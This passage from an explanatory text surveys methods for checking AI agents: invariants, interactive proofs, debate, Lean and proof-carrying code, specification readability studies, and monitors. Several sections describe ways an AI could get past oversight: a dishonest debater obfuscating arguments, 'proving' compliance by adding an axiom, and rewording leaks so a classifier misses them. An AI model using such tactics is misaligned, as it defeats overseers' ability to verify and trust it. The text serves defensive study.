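Invariants also work for systems with unlimited memory. Quota, the rule that refunds never outnumber approvals, needs an unbounded count, which no finite reward machine can keep. If each approval adds 1 to a balance, each refund subtracts 1, and the gateway blocks refunds when the balance is zero, then the balance always equals approvals minus refunds and is never negative. This invariant proves Quota without a cap on the count.

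### A ranking function for Reply

An invariant can rule out bad states, but it can't show that a complaint will eventually be answered. To show that, the AI can supply a ranking function, which assigns each state a whole number that falls with every step while a complaint is waiting. The number can't go below zero, so the wait must end.

In the toy model of the agent from the section on LTL, suppose the designer limits each visit to *checking* to three moments. A ranking function can then assign 4 to *new complaint*, then 3, 2 or 1 to *checking*, depending on how many moments are left, and 0 to *answering*. Without the limit, no ranking function exists, because the agent can stay in the same *checking* state, and that state's number would have to be lower than itself.

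A ranking function can exist even when no single deadline on the wait covers all customers, as when the limit on checking equals the customer's number of past orders. But when an answer depends on a supervisor's decision, the proof has to assume that the decision eventually comes.

### Some true claims have no short proof

The set of states a compliant system can reach is an invariant for its safety properties, but there may be no short formula for that set. If every compliant model had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, LTL model checking, which is PSPACE-complete, would be in NP, so NP would equal PSPACE. Few complexity theorists expect that, but nobody has ruled it out. Similarly, if every ReLU network with no violations had a short proof of that fact, NP would equal coNP.

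For harder tasks, the limit doesn't depend on a conjecture. Deciding whether any agent can guarantee a given LTL formula is 2EXPTIME-complete, and 2EXPTIME contains NEXPTIME, the exponential counterpart of NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1972 that NP and NEXPTIME differ, so some true claims that an agent can guarantee a formula have no short certificate.

These are again worst cases. Someone who designs a gateway usually has a reason to think it works, and that reason is often close to an invariant. An overseer who insists on a certificate therefore encourages designers to build systems that have one.

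### Asking the prover random questions

An overseer who can ask the prover randomly chosen questions can check much more. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs cover exactly the problems in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE), building on a technique by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and others.

Suppose an AI claims that none of the 2²⁰ assignments of 20 yes-or-no variables breaks a rule. The overseer turns the rule into a polynomial *g* that equals 1 for each assignment that breaks it and 0 for the rest. The AI's claim is then that the sum of *g* over all assignments is 0. They proceed like this:

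1. The AI sends a polynomial in the first variable alone, which should be the sum of *g* over the other 19.
2. The overseer checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The overseer picks a random number *r*, and the AI now has to defend the polynomial's value at *r*, which is a sum over only 19 variables.

After 20 rounds no variables are left, and the overseer computes *g* once to check the final value.

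If the original total is false, the AI has to send a false polynomial in the first round, since the true one would fail the check. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten points. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime near one billion, the chance that a random *r* is one of those points is about one in a hundred million. At any other *r*, the AI has another false claim to defend. Over 20 rounds, its chance of getting the false total accepted is about two in ten million. Shamir's full protocol needs extra steps to keep the degrees low.

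This saves work only for the overseer. The honest AI still has to compute the sums, which have up to a million terms here but up to 2³⁰⁰ with 300 variables. The theorem allows the honest AI unlimited computing power.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to help people judge questions that are too hard for them. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or simple program judges the end of the argument. Suppose debater A claims that a program ran for a billion steps and found no violation. A states what was in the program's memory halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and debater B says which one. They split that half in the same way, and after 30 rounds a single step remains for the judge to check. Irving and his co-authors showed that with optimal play, debate lets a polynomial-time judge settle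 any question in PSPACE.

They assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so B always knows which half is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains what can happen when that power is limited. Suppose A claims a number is prime, although it is the product of two huge primes. A splits the smaller numbers into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so B knows one interval contains a factor. But B can't find that interval without factoring the number, and no polynomial-time algorithm for factoring is known. This is an obfuscated argument, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had emerged in debate experiments.

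Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly efficient debate in 2024. It avoids the problem by requiring A to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then always win with a feasible amount of computation. The drawback is the length of the argument. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an AI that submits a large software change would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

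The 2025 protocol returns to splitting claims but changes the roles. A prover divides the claim into parts, and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward only if the debate shows an error in that direction, and a human judges the last round. If one of 100 parts is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever part the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains almost no reward from obfuscation.

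Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, match any dishonest prover while using a bounded multiple of the prover's computation. That multiple includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* parts per round, which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. An honest prover must be able to answer every question that comes up, and its argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each part's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If no stable argument exists, the protocol may reject a true claim. The theorem's original definition of stability contained an error, which three of the authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version.

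The stability requirement is a serious restriction for proofs of compliance. A claim that a billion steps are all correct fails if any one of them is wrong. Splitting the claim in half each round gives ρ = 2, and after 30 rounds the bound on the estimator's work exceeds 10¹⁸ operations. Checking the billion steps directly would take less work. The protocol seems better suited to claims that rest on many pieces of evidence, such as "customers generally understand the agent's emails".

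| Method | What the honest side must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Certificate | find the certificate, however long that takes |
| Interactive proof | compute anything in PSPACE |
| Debate (2018) | compute without limit |
| Doubly efficient debate | write out a full argument of feasible length |
| Prover-estimator debate | as prover, answer every part of a stable argument; as estimator, use a bounded multiple of the prover's computation |

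### Undecidable languages with checkable proofs

Users of a proof assistant such as Lean can state nearly anything that mathematicians can define, including "this program halts". No algorithm can decide which Lean statements have proofs. Every program that halts can be proved to halt by listing its steps, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Checking a given proof is much easier than searching for the answer. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, checks each step of the proof against fixed rules without searching. Some steps require long calculations, but the overseer can set a time limit and reject any proof that takes longer to check.

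An overseer who demands proofs can therefore use languages in which some questions are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine for every pair of rules with counters whether one implies the other, but an AI may be able to prove it for the shop's two rules. If the AI finds no proof, though, the overseer learns almost nothing, because the claim could be false or the AI might not have searched long enough. No computable formula gives a proof length at which the AI can stop searching. It seems safest to forbid any action that lacks a proof, as with the allowlist for emails.

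Kleppmann (2025) considers proofs one of the best applications of language models in *Prediction*, because the checker rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates. But the overseer must also check what the proof assumes. Lean's kernel accepts axioms without proof, so an AI could "prove" compliance by adding it as an axiom. The forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* criticizes much discussion of AI and verification for presuming that formal work can't be sloppy.

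A program can list the axioms behind a proof. Anthropic did this in 2026 for the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days using 13 million lines of Lean. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that its statement of the theorem matches the one in Lean's main mathematical library. Proofs about software also depend on assumptions other than axioms. The Ethereum Foundation lists those behind Lean proofs for SP1, a system that produces evidence that a program ran correctly. These assumptions include the correctness of the kernel, of the translation of SP1 into Lean, and of the Lean version of the processor's official description.

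### Proof-carrying code

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in 1997 as a way for a computer, the host, to safely run software from strangers. The host publishes a safety policy, such as "never write outside your own memory". The producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy, including an invariant for each loop. The host works out what needs proving from the code and the policy, then checks the proof before running the program. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or how they wrote it. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy.

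Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, applies the idea to the packages of instructions and scripts that AI agents use. Each package declares its capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to a network. The producer has to supply either a certificate that no session uses an undeclared capability or an example of a session that does. The agent's platform checks this evidence itself.

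Metere leaves the language model unverified and treats it as an opponent that may attempt any call. Part of the check is an exhaustive search of call sequences. With ten declared capabilities and one symbol for anything else, there are 11⁸ sequences of eight calls, or about 214 million, which is few enough for a program to go through. However, the certificate covers only which capabilities a package uses. A package that declares both "request approval" and "issue refund" could issue the refund before requesting approval, so Approval would need a separate proof.

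### What AI has proved about software

Until recently, few developers could afford such proofs. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose correctness proof appeared in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 of these test programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash,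 a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. The work took a few weeks.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports the total length of the proofs, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a single program of 18,000 machine instructions. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

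The comparison with seL4 is impressive but uneven, because "does not crash" is much weaker than "does what its specification says". A library that never crashes could still return the wrong refund amount. The library proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a particular model of Linux and the RISC-V processor. Some cover a version of the library that Claude had patched, and Claude failed to find proofs for some other targets. By contrast, researchers have kept extending the seL4 proofs. Proofcraft (2026) announced a proof that, on the widely used AArch64 processors, the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorisation. Like Same conduct, this property compares runs.

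AI has since proved stronger properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents verify the main code library behind the messaging service Signal. The agents proved that the unmodified machine code provides authentication and several kinds of secrecy, including protection of earlier messages if an attacker later steals a key. The proofs have about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust. An overseer could review 26,000 lines with considerable effort. Whether people can tell that those lines match what they intended is a separate problem.

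### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this approach from code to an AI system's effects on the world. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The certificate can also be a bound on the probability of harm. ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI.

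The main objection is that a proof about a world model guarantees nothing where the model is wrong. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough to get comparable guarantees about it. The shop could have this problem with Quota. The invariant assumes that each refund call pays the customer once. If the payment provider repeats a call after a slow connection, the shop loses money by paying the customer twice, and refunds outnumber approvals even though the proof is still valid. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, similarly warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing models and assumptions.

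The designer can use a more cautious model. If the model lets each call pay out zero, one or two times, the proof of Quota fails, and the designer learns that the gateway must count confirmed payments instead of calls. This works only for errors that somebody thought of. The overseer can also run a monitor that compares real events with the model and stops the agent when an event contradicts it. The monitor would detect the first double payment only after the money had gone. That may be acceptable for a refund, but not where the first error could be catastrophic.

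The same gap exists between a proof and a single recorded run. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts simple facts from an agent's log and a solver checks whether they satisfy the user's requirements. For example, the solver detects that a hotel booking starts on 15 March although the flight arrives on the 16th. This method was 16.6% more accurate on average than having a language model judge the whole log. However, the proof covers only the logic, so a wrongly extracted arrival date leads to a proof of the wrong verdict. The researchers measured accuracy against the majority vote of three AI models, so an error that most of them made would count as correct. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge model in the main tests.

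The objection matters more for Honesty than for Approval or Quota. Approval and Quota need a model of a gateway and a payment system, which engineers can describe in detail and test. For Honesty, the world model would have to predict what the overseer will believe after reading an email, and nobody has a model of human belief precise enough to support a useful proof.

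## Can people tell whether a specification says what they meant?

A program can check that a gateway satisfies ¬refund W approval, but only people can confirm that this formula states what the shop wanted. Researchers have often assumed that people can do this, because formal specifications are exact and fairly short. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) identified 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, none of which reported a test with outside readers.

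### Sixty-two people and a game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which extends LTL with time limits and comparisons between numbers. Each case showed a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's moves. To win, blue had to bring a flag home and avoid the red players, who never moved.

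Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. They could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can satisfy it" or "invalid because it allows plans that lose". Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. Some cases showed the raw formula, some an indented English version and some a decision tree. Participants first worked through practice questions with feedback, and they earned money for each correct answer.

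On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. That isn't enough, because a specification is valid only if every plan it allows wins. For an overseer, this error is more dangerous than rejecting a valid specification, because it means approving a rule that permits harm.

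Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28). But the 13 participants who counted as familiar were highly confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

All participants were new to this task, and even experts rarely validate specifications by hand, so a trained overseer might do better. But the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu told MIT News that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

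Training has not solved the problem so far. In a follow-up study, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested active learning, in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. Accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and they found no significant difference between participants who had active learning, those who also got feedback, and those who had neither.

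### Common mistakes with "always" and "until"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied which mistakes people make with LTL. They began after a speaker at a research colloquium made an error while introducing the logic and did not notice it. In three rounds, with 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 more students, they asked people to translate in both directions:

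| Group | Wrong when writing LTL | Wrong when reading LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| Students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

These rates probably overstate the errors on ordinary formulas, because the researchers had picked questions that caused many mistakes in an earlier round. The mistakes themselves could easily occur in the shop's rules:

| Intention | Mistaken formula | What the formula requires |
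|---|---|---|
| Every complaint eventually gets an answer | complaint → F answer | an answer only if a complaint arrives at moment 0 |
| No refund comes before an approval, which may never come | ¬refund U approval | an approval must eventually come |
| The agent sends exactly one welcome email | F(welcome ∧ X G ¬welcome) | at least one welcome email, and eventually a last one |

The most common mistake when writing formulas was leaving out "always", as in the first row. The mistake in the second row is confusing U with the weak until, W. Half of the first group of students and nine of the 11 in the last group made this mistake when reading formulas.

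Better notation can help with some mistakes. The first group of students used a version of LTL with X written as "after", and some of them misunderstood the word. Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state" for the last group, and their data suggest this was an improvement. But renaming an operator does not keep people from leaving out an "always".

Example runs may be more useful. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data and found that Greenman's participants were better at judging whether a single run satisfies a formula than Siu's participants were at judging all possible plans. The comparison is rough, because Greenman's participants had all studied LTL and had only two answers to choose from. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example runs and asking them to choose between several specifications.

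The implication check could supply those examples. If the overseer is unsure whether to use U or W in Approval, a program can search for a run that satisfies one formula and violates the other. It would find a run in which neither an approval nor a refund ever occurs, and the overseer would only have to decide whether that run is acceptable. Siu and colleagues did not test this method.

### Letting a language model translate

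An overseer who finds formulas hard to write can describe the intention in English and have a language model translate it. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works for PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the initial state and the goal, and a planner then searches for actions that reach the goal.

A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems that GPT-4o wrote, but only 24.8% matched the description. In most cases, the planner would have returned a correct plan for the wrong problem. The best model, a version of Gemma 2 27B trained for the task, matched the description 34.2% of the time. Many errors were formal mistakes, such as adding object types that the planning domain did not use.

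Dantas and colleagues rely on these figures when they call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, but newer models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark, with up to two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 got 93% to 98% right, depending on the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right.

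The remaining errors matter most when the language cannot express the intention. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 goals from employees of a video game testing company, more than half of them from people who had never used PDDL. The available PDDL vocabulary could not express 45 of the goals. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, but each produced a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible ones. A user who receives such a formula gets no warning that part of the intention is missing.

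Both studies had reference answers or experts to catch such errors. An overseer might use a second language model instead. Rosa and colleagues tested the reliability of such a critic with a manual audit of 24 translations, and found that it approved three of the seven that misrepresented the task and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The critic in their main experiments was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old model, so a stronger one might do better.

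### Reviewing the bounds before the policy

In *AUTOCEDAR*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) have the reviewer settle the requirements before a model writes any policy. Their system produces policies in Cedar, a language for permitting or forbidding individual requests, and checks each policy against two kinds of bound. The policy must allow every request within a floor and none outside a ceiling.

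Suppose the shop's instructions are "The agent may refund approved orders. It may never refund an order under fraud investigation." The floor is the set of refunds for approved orders that are not under investigation. If the instructions list every permitted kind of refund, the ceiling is the same set, so the policy must match it exactly. If the list may be incomplete, the ceiling excludes only refunds for orders under investigation.

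The reviewer, who can be a person or a language model, approves the vocabulary, a map of which requests each sentence covers, and one small condition per sentence, shown in plain English. AutoCedar calculates the bounds from these pieces, so the reviewer does not have to judge the bounds as a whole. A language model then writes the policy, and Cedar's solver looks for a request that violates a bound. If it finds one, the model gets the request as a counterexample and tries again.

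On 200 cases with reference policies, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the right requests in 178 (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar completed 197 policies, and all of them satisfied their own bounds, but 19 (about 10%) differed from the reference. The bounds were wrong in all 19, and in 17 they required the policy to allow something it should have denied.

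A mistake in the vocabulary is especially hard to notice. In one example, a musician wants "band members" to be able to download her unreleased album. If the vocabulary gives each user only a role, such as "band member", members of any band can download it. Every later check uses the same vocabulary, so none can detect the error.

Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. In a separate study, 14 people compared its policies with directly generated ones and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 judgements. This result is encouraging, but it is easier to choose the better of two policies than to find a flaw in a single policy.

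*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* uses a language model, rather than reviewed bounds, to judge whether its Cedar policies match the instructions. It was tested on 88 rules for a medical records assistant. Earlier work had coded only 23 of them by hand, and the generated policies covered more. In replays of recorded runs of ordinary tasks, the policies blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change. The agents may really have broken these rules, but the study did not measure whether an agent could still do its job under them.

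### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A formula of the form "if A, then B" is vacuously true when A never occurs. Suppose the proposition "complaint" becomes true only when a customer uses the complaint form, and the shop has replaced the form with a chat window. A model checker will report that the system satisfies G(complaint → F answer), even if the agent ignores every complaint in the chat.

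A program can detect some of these cases by replacing part of the formula with "false" and checking again. For example, replacing F answer turns Reply into G ¬complaint, which means that complaints never occur. If the model satisfies this too, the original check didn't test whether complaints get answered. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM developed such checks in 1997 and reported that about 20% of formulas held vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design. In their experience, this always pointed to a real problem. AutoCedar similarly rejects conditions that no request meets or that every request meets.

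However, the program cannot determine whether a vacuous result is a mistake. The rule "after a fraud alert, no refunds until a supervisor clears it" might hold only because there are no fraud alerts, which is fine. The check can also miss a rule that is vacuous in practice if the model includes complaints but the real labelling function never reports any. Someone who knows the shop has to notice that a week without complaints is implausible.

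### A correct monitor with a 1% labelling error

In the privacy rule, G ¬leak, the labelling function does the difficult part. Suppose someone has proved that the monitor blocks every email with the label "leak", but the labels come from a learned classifier that misses 1% of real leaks. A short run might look like this:

| Moment | What the agent tries to send | Real leak? | Label | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
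| 0 | an invoice to the customer it belongs to | no | no leak | allows |
| 1 | a card number to a courier | yes | leak | blocks |
| 2 | a card number to a courier, with the digits spelled out | yes | no leak | allows |

The email at moment 2 violates Privacy. But no email labeled "leak" has gone out, so the monitor reports no violation, and an auditor who checks the log with the same labels will find none either. The proof remains valid because it is only about labels.

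If the agent attempts 200 leaks in a year and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The formula can make a labelling error worse. Suppose a classifier reads supervisors' messages and mistakes 1% of ordinary ones for approvals. After 100 ordinary messages, the probability of at least one false approval is about 63%. Under ¬refund W approval, the monitor allows every refund after the first false approval. If the rule requires a separate approval for each order, a false approval affects only one order.

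Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an agent that finds a wording the classifier misses can use it again. If the classifier catches all 300 leaks in a test, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses at most about 1% of leaks like those in the test. But this bound may not apply to leaks an agent has worded to avoid detection.

Once "leak" is defined in a description logic, only simpler facts need to be labeled, but for a word like "harmful" there may be no simpler facts that everyone agrees on.

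### Formal languages or a written constitution

In *Using Formal Languages*, the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith expects people to communicate with computers mostly in natural language, but she still argues for formal languages in safety-critical systems. Sentences in a formal language have a defined meaning, the meaning of a long sentence follows from its parts, and programs can draw sound conclusions from these sentences. Formal languages also let people use existing methods for verification and synthesis.

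Her examples are instructions for a household robot. One is to help a person out of a car, close the door and walk them to the sidewalk. A robot that does half of this should not get half the reward, because it might leave the person in the road. A reward machine can express this by giving the reward only at the end.

Some of her other examples are harder to formalise. "Do not vacuum while someone in the house is sleeping" translates into a simple formula, but the robot needs a reliable way to tell who is asleep. "Always serve the person who has been waiting the longest" compares people, which is awkward to express in plain LTL.

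The main alternative is a constitution, a document that sets out an AI model's principles in natural language. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to such principles, and developers then train it on the results. A constitution can state all eight of the shop's intentions. For example, Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes principles against behaving differently when tested and against creating false impressions through technically true statements. The second principle covers the true but misleading email about the returned refund. A constitution can also give reasons, which may help a model with cases that nobody foresaw, such as the customer's accountant.

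However, a constitution has no formal semantics, so nothing determines exactly which runs comply. No program can prove that two principles never conflict, or that the document implies a regulator's rule. People or other models have to judge compliance, and they may disagree. The evidence that the method works is also limited. Dantas and colleagues rated 12 of their 38 studies as having a high risk of bias, including the original Constitutional AI study. Typical faults in that group include narrow evaluation and AI judges without independent correct answers.

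In practice, formulas and constitutions differ less in precision than they seem to. A formula is exact only down to its atomic propositions, and "sensitive" can be as vague in a labelling function as in a constitution. An exact meaning also doesn't help much if the overseer misreads the formula. But a formula makes mistakes easier to locate. If a run gets the wrong verdict, the overseer can check whether the labels are right, and if they are, the formula must be wrong. With a constitution, a dispute over the verdict may be about what the words mean.

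Prose and formulas can also work together. AutoCedar records which sentence each condition came from. If, in the album example, the reviewer decides that "the producer may also download any track" covers only the producer of that album, only that sentence needs a new translation, and the reviewer's other approvals remain valid. A shop could keep its constitution as the main text and link each formula to the sentence it translates, so that the overseer can see which principles a program checks and which still depend on someone's judgement.
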